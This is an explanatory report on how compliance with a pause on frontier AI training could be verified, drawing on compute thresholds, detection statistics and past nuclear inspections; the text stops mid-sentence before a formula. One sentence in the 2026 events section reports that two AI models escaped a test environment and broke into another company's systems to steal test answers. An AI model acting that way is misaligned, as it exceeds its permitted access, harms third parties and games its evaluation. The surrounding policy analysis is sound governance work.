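# Verifying that a pause on frontier AI training is being observed

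## What a training pause would forbid and what must be checked

A pause on frontier AI training is an agreed or declared halt to making new AI models above a stated size. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day, which come mainly from a handful of companies in the United States and China. Under the usual proposal, people could keep using existing models. No government has adopted such a pause, but researchers have drafted several, and in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue publicly for slowing down.

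Anyone who pauses training because others have promised to do the same needs some reason to believe them, and verification means supplying that reason. The verifier is whoever does the checking, which might be an international inspectorate, an intelligence agency or a team of auditors.

### Training, inference and compute

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, a computer runs a piece of text through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, without changing the weights.

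Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which AI chips are built to do. An operator can therefore switch a chip from inference to training by loading different software, without changing anything on the outside of the chip or the building. This is the main reason a pause that allows inference to continue is harder to check than one that switches everything off.

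A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A common rule of thumb puts that total at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference, which is running the finished model, takes about 2 × N FLOP per token, so the same amount of arithmetic would let the model read or write about 30 trillion tokens. The most popular services process more than that. A site's total use of computing power ("compute") is therefore not enough to determine whether it was used for training or inference.

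FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Since companies own many different chips, researchers convert them to H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two.

### Where the proposals draw the line

A pause needs a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run is banned or must be monitored. Among the main proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets the lowest threshold for a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff think that AI far smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22.

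*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals and finds that four name thresholds. Besides the Scher draft, these are a "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Banned above | Monitored or licensed above | Limits on computing speed |
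|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, license above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, license above 10^18 |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and so does the hardware a cheater would need. Very roughly, a thousand H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in a month, while a 10^27 FLOP run would need a million to finish in the same time. The speed limits add a second barrier, since hardware running at 10^19 FLOP/s needs 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, it needs about four months.

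Scher and colleagues set the limit as low as 10^24 FLOP because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. They accept that their limit is below the compute used to train some models already in public use. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep running both, but nobody could train another model at that scale. Outsiders can't easily tell how many planned runs a ban at 10^27 FLOP would stop, because companies publish too little about the compute used for their models.

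Without the separate limit on further training, a party could keep improving an existing frontier model through a series of runs, none of which would count as a large run.

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same compute each year, so a run just under the threshold in 2028 would produce a stronger model than one in 2025. For this reason, the Scher draft also restricts some AI research and lets the parties change the thresholds later. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, that even if a verifier proved beyond doubt that a run used fewer than X operations, deciding whether X was the right number would take a separate analysis. Below, we mostly take the threshold as given and consider whether anyone could check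 compliance with it.

### Who has to be convinced

A pause could be a treaty between states, an agreement among companies, or one company's promise about its own training, and the party that doubts compliance is different in each case.

Under a treaty, the party that needs convincing is a rival government, which has its own intelligence agencies and must consider that the other state may be helping its companies hide violations. Baker and colleagues want their verification methods to work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. Scher and colleagues propose a scheme in which the United States and China must each be able to check compliance to their own satisfaction, by their own means if necessary. They focus on these two countries because, by their 2025 estimates, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, while the next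 developer would probably take a couple of years if both paused and nobody enforced the rule elsewhere. An inspectorate would be of little use if either government remained unsure, even if every other country were satisfied.

In a deal among companies, each would lose ground if a competitor cheated, but none wants to open its code and plans to the others, so they need a neutral party to check compliance. A government can help because it can compel its own companies to produce records, which it cannot do with a foreign power. The law can also be an obstacle. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

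A company that pauses alone has to convince regulators, customers, its own staff, and perhaps rivals deciding whether to follow that it has paused, and it holds nearly all the evidence. Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic has committed to this. Such evaluators can report on one company's conduct, which is enough for a pause of this kind, but they could not report on a secret project in another country.

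### Events of 2026

The subject moved from research papers into politics in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Soon afterward, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

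The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the world now "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Verification is a large part of what is missing. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules with some way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

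On September 12, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). This fell short of a pause, since Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take in outside evaluators too (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). According to the same story, Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. A training pause goes further than any of these.

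Neither government welcomed the idea. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), President Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". The two governments did agree later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, to set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round was due in November, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. No public report of it seems to have appeared by early December.

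Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI the same day. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. The presidents are due to meet again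 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither has publicly offered a limit on training, so a treaty looks distant. The case for working on verification now is that the tools take years to build, and a government that wanted a pause quickly would have to use whatever existed.

### Three questions for a verifier

The verifier has to answer three questions wherever the threshold lies. A data center is a declared site if its owner has reported it to the verifier, and an undeclared site if nobody has.

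1. Are the declared sites free of prohibited work?
2. Do all new chips reach declared sites?
3. Do undeclared sites exist?

The list follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who speak of preventing escape from the control regime, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of resources, and detecting hidden capacity. Baker and colleagues instead ask whether the declared uses of compute obey the rules, and then whether there are any undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. Their version makes clear that a declared site can host undeclared work, which the numbered list could obscure. If a company reports that a cluster spent March serving a chatbot, the verifier has to establish both that it did so and that it did no other computing that month, because a true but incomplete report could omit a training run.

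If every chip that leaves a factory after the pause begins ends up in a declared site, the verifier has to search for hidden hardware only once, among chips that already existed when the pause began. But if some are diverted to undeclared sites, those sites can keep growing and the verifier has to keep searching.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they cover declared sites more than either of the other problems. They also expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as the threshold falls. Inspectors at a declared site watch each chip whatever the threshold is, so a lower threshold raises their costs without defeating the method. But it makes a hidden site harder to find, because the building can be smaller and many more buildings resemble it. The choice between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP therefore determines how small a site the verifier must be able to find.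 Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which works out to at least several times 10^24 FLOP, so a run just over the strictest proposed threshold could be too small for the methods they describe.

A pause is harder to verify than many other rules because the verifier must show that something is not happening. One good piece of evidence, such as a leaked log or a new model that no permitted run could have produced, can prove that somebody has carried out a large training run, however much of the world went unsearched. Showing that nobody is carrying one out requires ruling it out in the unsearched places too. If an inspector visits 95 of a country's 100 data centers and finds nothing, a cheater could still be using one of the other five or a building that was never on the list, or could wait until the inspector has left. A method can be excellent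 at confirming that a known giant cluster is running and still be nearly useless for ruling out a small one. Each kind of evidence should therefore be judged by how often it would miss a real violation.

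## How the absence of violations can be shown

A search that finds nothing is evidence of compliance only to the extent that it would probably have found a violation if there had been one. The strength of that evidence can be calculated with simple arithmetic, which works the same way for satellite images, chip counts and interviews.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 100 governments have promised to pause and 20 of them are secretly cheating. A verifier who cannot tell them apart should give each a 20% chance of cheating. The verifier then searches all 100 with a method that catches 90% of cheats, which exposes 18 and misses 2. The 80 honest governments also come up clean, so 2 of the 82 clean results, or 2.4%, belong to cheats. A method that catches only half of cheats would leave 10 among 90 clean results, or 11%.

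The probability of cheating after a clean search can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If p is the probability of cheating before the search and d is the probability that the search would detect cheating if it were happening, that probability is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). This assumes for now that a search never wrongly flags an honest party.

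| Chance of cheating before the search | After a clean search that catches 20% of cheats | Catches 50% | Catches 90% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% | 1% |

The starting probability is a matter of judgment, and the US and Chinese governments would probably not agree on it. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, it needs a search that catches 99% of violations and finds nothing to lower that estimate to 1%. If it starts at 20%, a search that catches 96% is enough.

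Researchers can at least test the catch rate by staging a mock violation and sending inspectors to look for it. Baker and colleagues call for this kind of exercise, known as red-teaming, as do Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Whoever stages the violation has to know how the search works. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI training, Shavit (2023) assumes a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party picks the violation that the search is worst at finding. If a satellite survey finds 95% of ordinary large data centers but only 10% of those built to be hidden, the catch rate to use in Bayes' rule is much closer to 10%.

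A search can also lower the starting probability of a violation, because people who expect to be caught may not cheat. If a cheat would gain G from an undetected violation and lose L if caught, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain once the probability of detection, d, is greater than G / (G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, that threshold is 20%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, gave 90% as its "high" detection probability for checks on nuclear accounts and 20% as its "low" one in the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*. A search at the low level might deter a government with a lot to lose, but it would do little to reassure a rival, because finding nothing would reduce a 20% suspicion only to 17%.

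### Combining searches

Several mediocre searches can together provide strong evidence that no one is cheating. If three searches each catch half of all cheats and their failures are independent, together they will miss one cheat in eight. Three clean results would then lower a 20% suspicion of cheating to 3%. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently caught half of cheats, six clean results would lower the same 20% suspicion to 0.4%.

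Independence here means that when one method misses a violation, the next is no more likely than usual to miss it too. Methods often aren't independent in this sense, because a single trick can defeat several of them. Wasil and colleagues list ways of evading each of the methods they study. A data center built inside a power plant could escape monitoring of the electricity grid, and its appearance and heat could match those of an ordinary power plant in satellite images. A small, loyal team could weaken both whistleblower programs and interviews, because its members are less likely to report the project and easier to coach. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and the result depends heavily on how close to independent the layers are.

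Suppose that 30% of cheats hide where none of three detection methods can find them. Each method still catches half of all cheats, because it catches about 71% of the others. All three together miss about 32% of cheats, compared with 12.5% if they failed independently, and three clean results leave a 7.3% chance of cheating instead of 3%. A fourth method with the same blind spot would lower that chance only to 7.1%, and a hundred more could not bring it below about 7%. A fourth method that caught half of cheats wherever they hid would lower it to 3.8%. After the first few searches, a verifier should therefore spend its money on methods that fail for different reasons, even if each is weaker.

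### How many random checks are enough

A verifier with a list of things to check, such as the chips at declared sites, can check a random sample instead of the whole list. If a share f of the items is in violation and the verifier checks n items at random, the probability of missing every violation is (1 − f)^n. If f is 1%, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 / f, so a share of 0.1% requires about 3,000. The length of the list makes almost no difference, so 300 checks are about as good for ten million chips as for ten thousand.

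The IAEA uses a version of this for lists of known length. Its 2022 glossary gives the number of items to check as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items on the list, β is the chance of a miss that the agency will accept, and D is the smallest number of items a cheat would have to tamper with to obtain a worrying amount of material. Inspectors therefore have to decide what a cheat would need before they decide how many items to check.

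The formula holds only if an inspector who checks an offending chip always recognizes the violation. If the inspector recognizes it only half the time, and the failures are random, the verifier needs 600 checks instead of 300. If the inspector can never detect logs forged in a particular format, more checks won't help. The IAEA similarly distinguishes random errors, which inspectors can reduce by repeating a measurement, from systematic errors, which they can't reduce that way.

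Violations must also leave a trace that lasts until the check, since an operator can stop a training job in minutes. Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory, so that an inspector who picks the chip months later can ask which training run produced them. A violator must also not know in advance which items the inspector will choose. The IAEA's standard agreements allow it to make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

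The most serious limitation of random checks is that they cover only listed chips, so a chip at an undeclared site cannot be picked. Shavit points out that his system could not detect training runs small enough to be done on older chips that governments cannot locate and on less efficient consumer hardware. If 5,000 H100s were missing from the list, their owner could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Even checking every listed chip every day would not rule out a run of that size.

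### How much a cheat would need

Nuclear inspectors at a plant aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a "significant quantity" of material or more, rather than to account for every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which it might be possible to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

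The counterpart for a training pause is the smallest amount of chip time that could complete a banned run. If an H100 sustains 40% of its top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s during training (its utilization), it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Dividing each compute threshold by that figure gives the number of chips a cheat would need. The last column gives the sampling formula's result for a country with a million H100s on its list, assuming that an inspector can recognize any chip that took part in a 90-day run.

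| Compute threshold | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | H100s needed to finish in a year | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 79 | 9,300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | 930 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 92 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 79,000 | 8 |

Each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the verifier's checks by ten. Lowering it from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP raises the sample from 8 chips to more than 9,000, which is still only about 1% of the list. Undeclared sites are harder to rule out, because the 320 chips needed at 10^24 FLOP fit in 40 standard eight-chip servers, and a small enough site could escape satellites and electricity records. The Scher draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models lowers the number to 32 chips, or four servers.

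Different assumptions would change these numbers by a factor of a few. If each chip had four times the computing power of an H100, a violator would need a quarter as many. Training over a longer period also requires fewer chips, but a year-long project gives staff more time to reveal it and the verifier more time to find it.

The table also helps answer a question from *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues: if a foolproof system covers 80% of a country's computing hardware, how worried should others be about the other 20%? They answer that it depends on the political reasons for the agreement. For a training pause, it also depends on the threshold and on how much hardware the country has. If a country has a million H100s, the 200,000 left uncovered could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks and a 10^27 FLOP run in under five months. Covering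 80% of that country's hardware would not be nearly enough, even under the loosest proposed ban.

### Accounting for chip time

A verifier can show the absence of violations indirectly by establishing what chips were doing, because a chip that spent an hour on one job did not spend that hour at full speed on another. Harack and colleagues note that computing power is finite, so the more of it a party can account for, the smaller any hidden activity must be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a procedure in which a data center would keep a register of what its chips did, the verifier would confirm that the register was accurate, and together they would show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

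A site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The verifier needs to account for a little over two-thirds of the chip-hours to rule out a 10^25 FLOP run there, and about 97% to rule out a 10^24 FLOP run. At a site with 100,000 chips, ruling out a 10^24 FLOP run requires accounting for 99.7%.

Small errors matter at that level. If the operator of the 10,000-chip site overstates the time each job took by 5%, it frees the equivalent of 500 chips, which is more than enough for a 10^24 run. To catch this, a verifier would need to work out how efficiently the cluster could run each job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Unaccounted-for computing capacity also adds up across sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that cheats could spread one training run across several data centers of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so a verifier who accepts a small gap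 at each of 20 sites may miss an unacceptable total.

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the expected error in a plutonium reprocessing plant's material accounts as 1%, expressed as a standard deviation. For a plant that handles 800 kg between stocktakings, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. The agency therefore supplements the accounts with seals, cameras and other surveillance. A verifier of a low compute threshold would probably need similar measures at large sites, because a violation could be smaller than the error in even good accounts.

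### False alarms

Real searches sometimes produce false alarms. A power surge may come from a failed cooling system, and a missing chip may be in a repair shop. In 2001 the IAEA usually set the false alarm probability for its accounting tests at 5% or less. A 5% rate hardly changes the value of a clean result. In the example with a 20% initial chance of cheating and a 90% catch rate, it raises the chance of cheating after a clean result from 2.4% to 2.6%.

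When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms, so a single alarm is a good reason to look again but not enough to justify abandoning a treaty. Suppose a verifier tests 100 honest sites every month with a 5% false alarm rate. It will get about 60 false alarms a year. If instead 1% of sites are cheating and the test catches 90% of them, a site that sets off an alarm has only a 15% chance of being one of the cheats. If a second, independent test of the same quality also sounds the alarm, that chance rises to 77%.

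Using more methods makes this worse. If a verifier treats an alarm from any of six methods as suspicious, and each has a 5% false alarm rate, an honest party will trigger at least one about 26% of the time. The verifier can demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then it will miss more cheats. Or it can keep the alarms sensitive and have a quick, routine way to resolve them. The IAEA does this. It first investigates a discrepancy in the records, and may conclude that material is missing only if nobody can explain the discrepancy.

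Showing that no violation has occurred requires cooperation, which a guilty party has reason to withhold. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and also presume that it indicates a more serious one. An inspector who is refused entry could then report a clear violation, although a procedural one.

### Finding a violation in time

Finding every violation is of limited use if they are found a year too late. Wasil and colleagues say warnings should be both reliable and early, meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

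The IAEA bases its deadlines for detecting a diversion on "conversion time", its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to come more often for materials that are easier to use. The IAEA's 2001 glossary set detection goals of one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

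For a pause, the closest counterpart of conversion time is restart time, which is how long a party would need to resume prohibited training after leaving or breaking the pause. Restart time is very short for chips already running inference, because they need only new software. It is longer if the operator has switched the chips off and disconnected them, and it could be months if inspectors have removed them from the building.

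However, a party that restarts training has no new model until the run ends, so the verifier can also act during the run. Suppose a party can restart in a day and needs 90 days to train, and other governments need 30 days to confirm a suspicion and 30 more to respond. The verifier then has to notice the violation within about a month. If the party first had to spend three months reinstalling its chips, and inspectors could see it doing so, the verifier would have about four months.

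A prohibited training run at a large declared site may be very short. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^24 in just under three. If a verifier made eleven visits a year on random days, there would be a 95% chance that at least one fell during a 90-day run. For a three-day run, the same chance would require about 360 visits a year, or almost one a day. The IAEA's rules allow continuous inspection at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A pause with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would need equivalent inspection at every large cluster that stayed in use, or reliable records of what the chips did between visits.

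According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, the IAEA has in practice put more emphasis on ruling out the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material than on its other goal, detecting a loss promptly (FDD 2017). Copying that priority would be a mistake in a training pause because, as Shavit notes, once a banned run has produced a model, people can copy its weights undetected. Inspectors who discover missing plutonium late may still be able to recover it, but they could never be sure of having found every copy of the weights.

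## What past weapons inspections show about proving absence

Since the Second World War, inspectors have tried several times to show that a country did not have banned weapons. They largely succeeded in South Africa but not in Iraq, which the United States then invaded over weapons that no longer existed.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist.

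Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Good intelligence would improve both figures. Even so, a government that wanted near-certainty of catching a violation should have refused seven visits, though three could have been acceptable to one content with a fair chance.

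The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required inspectors. Negotiators of a training pause could similarly raise the compute threshold until they could verify compliance without intrusive visits, but smaller runs would remain legal.

### Reconstructing South Africa's production

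South Africa secretly built and dismantled six nuclear weapons before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear plants and materials. The list included hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, which SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm peace research institute, calls the first official sign of a weapons program. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to find out whether the list was complete.

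Whether a declaration was complete was a fairly new question for the agency. Former inspectors explain in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the US government laboratory PNNL, that a declaration is correct if the state has everything listed in it, and complete if the state has nothing else.

South Africa gave IAEA inspectors exceptional access. Stumpf (1995), who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, describes a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 missions and carried out more than 150 inspections of individual sites, according to the agency's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

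The obvious test was to compare the uranium that went into the enrichment plant with what came out. Only the isotope uranium-235 is useful for a bomb of this kind, and it makes up 0.711% of natural uranium. The plant split natural uranium into a little enriched product and a great deal of depleted waste, so:

uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the waste

The South African operators had measured the product carefully but had barely measured the waste, because they thought it worthless. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the waste as about 371 tonnes, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456% and a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Across all the waste, one standard deviation amounts to 263 kg of uranium-235. South Africa used a margin of two standard deviations, or 526 kg.

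Albright's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) reports that seven weapon cores had held a total of 385 kg of highly enriched uranium, which works out to roughly 48 kg of uranium-235 per bomb. The margin of error was therefore enough for about eleven bombs. The gap in the accounts was about two bombs' worth, less than a fifth of that margin. Cochran inferred that South Africa had declared less than the balance implied. Poor measurement could easily explain such a gap, but so could hidden material.

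The inspectors instead worked out how much the plant could have made. They used records of when each part had run, what had broken, how much material had been lost to chemical reactions and, from 1980 on, how much electricity the plant had consumed. One inspector rebuilt 15 years of operations with a hand calculator and told PNNL he did not know the declared figure until he had given his own. To rule out forgery, the team had the FBI and agencies in other countries date samples of the records' paper and ink.

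This worked only because the plant had kept its records. The rules required it to preserve them for five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. A verifier of a training pause would also depend on old records to account for chips bought and used before the pause began. Governments that might want a pause later could ask data centers now to keep records of their purchases, power use and computing jobs.

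The IAEA team first reported in September 1992 that it had found "no evidence" that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) also describes the team's visit to an air force range in the Kalahari Desert. The inspectors saw a corrugated metal building there and were told that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. They took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a bomb at the site, but it had drilled two shafts there to do so. Stumpf writes that in 1987 it put a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts, which was presumably the building the inspectors saw.

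The member states had asked about materials and facilities, so South Africa's dismantled weapons program was strictly outside the team's task. Still, the team had visited a nuclear test site, and its report gave no hint of what the site was. Soviet officials had spotted the site in 1977 and alerted the United States. The team's leader told PNNL that the inspectors would eventually have had to raise the subject of weapons, because South Africa had far more enriched uranium than it needed for its research reactor. President F. W. de Klerk admitted the program in March 1993.

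In September 1993, after 21 months of checking records, the IAEA wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the plant could have produced. Some gaps remained, even though the country wanted the inspectors to succeed. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, and the accounts of a second enrichment plant still did not balance. Inspectors then spent years measuring traces of enriched uranium in thousands of waste drums, which raised the inventory slightly.

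### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had come close to building a nuclear one. After its defeat, UN inspectors went in to find and destroy what was left. They worked there until December 1998, and again from November 2002 until just before the invasion of March 2003. They visited suspect sites, destroyed equipment and questioned staff.

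*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq at first concealed most of its biological program and parts of its nuclear program. Inspectors learned of them only years later, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The paper adds that US intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The agencies had almost no direct evidence, but they reasoned that a country so good at concealment would leave little to find. Further clean inspections can hardly change the minds of analysts who believe this, because they would expect the same result from a guilty Iraq.

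After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the occupied country. It concluded that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programs by 1996, but had planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Iraq had nothing to hide but still obstructed inspectors, apparently to protect Saddam Hussein. Nearly all the obstruction was at sites connected with his personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had the job of concealing the weapons programs, also supplied his guards. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings of meetings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman cite research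 by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for a common alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. But a refusal is evidence of cheating only if cheats refuse more often than honest parties do. If 90% of cheats and 10% of honest parties would refuse a visit, a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 50% to 90%. If 80% of honest parties would refuse too, it raises the probability only to 53%. Baker and colleagues propose that an agreement should presume that refusing to cooperate indicates a more serious violation, but this is reasonable only if the agreement first gives honest parties a safe way to cooperate.

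Coe and Vaynman argue, against some other scholars, that inspections could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. They reason that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible facility continuously, and that the Iraq Survey Group managed a comparable search at modest cost. However, the survey group had access that no treaty could offer, because an army had removed the government. Even a perfect search in 2002 would also have left Iraq's scientists in place, able to start again when the inspectors left.

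### The IAEA's "broader conclusion"

The discoveries in Iraq and South Africa helped push the IAEA to look for undeclared material everywhere. States can now sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places than the basic safeguards agreement does. For states with both agreements in force, the agency may draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities that year.

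To reach this verdict, the agency must have found "no indication" that the state diverted declared material and "no indication" of undeclared material or activities, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* explains. The verdict's value therefore depends on how hard the agency looked. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

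Many states have never received the broader conclusion. For 2024 the IAEA gave it to 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force. For 61 others it could vouch only for declared material. In June 2026 the European Union told the agency's board that 75 states had the conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation. South Africa first received it in the agency's statement for 2010, nineteen years after letting inspectors in.

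The conclusion also has to be renewed every year, and inspectors quickly lose confidence in it when they lose access. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year. It also could not confirm that Iran had stopped enriching. A training pause would need a similar limit on how long a clean result stays valid, but it would have to be much shorter than a year because a cluster can finish a banned run in weeks.

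### Why access that reassures can also do harm

Coe and Vaynman think Iraq's dilemma explains why arms control is rare. A deal needs enough transparency to reassure the state doing the monitoring. It must also keep the monitored state secure, so inspectors must not learn so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or arming than by complying.

They set this out in a mathematical model. In each period, a state that secretly tries to arm pays a cost k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state will keep to a deal only if:

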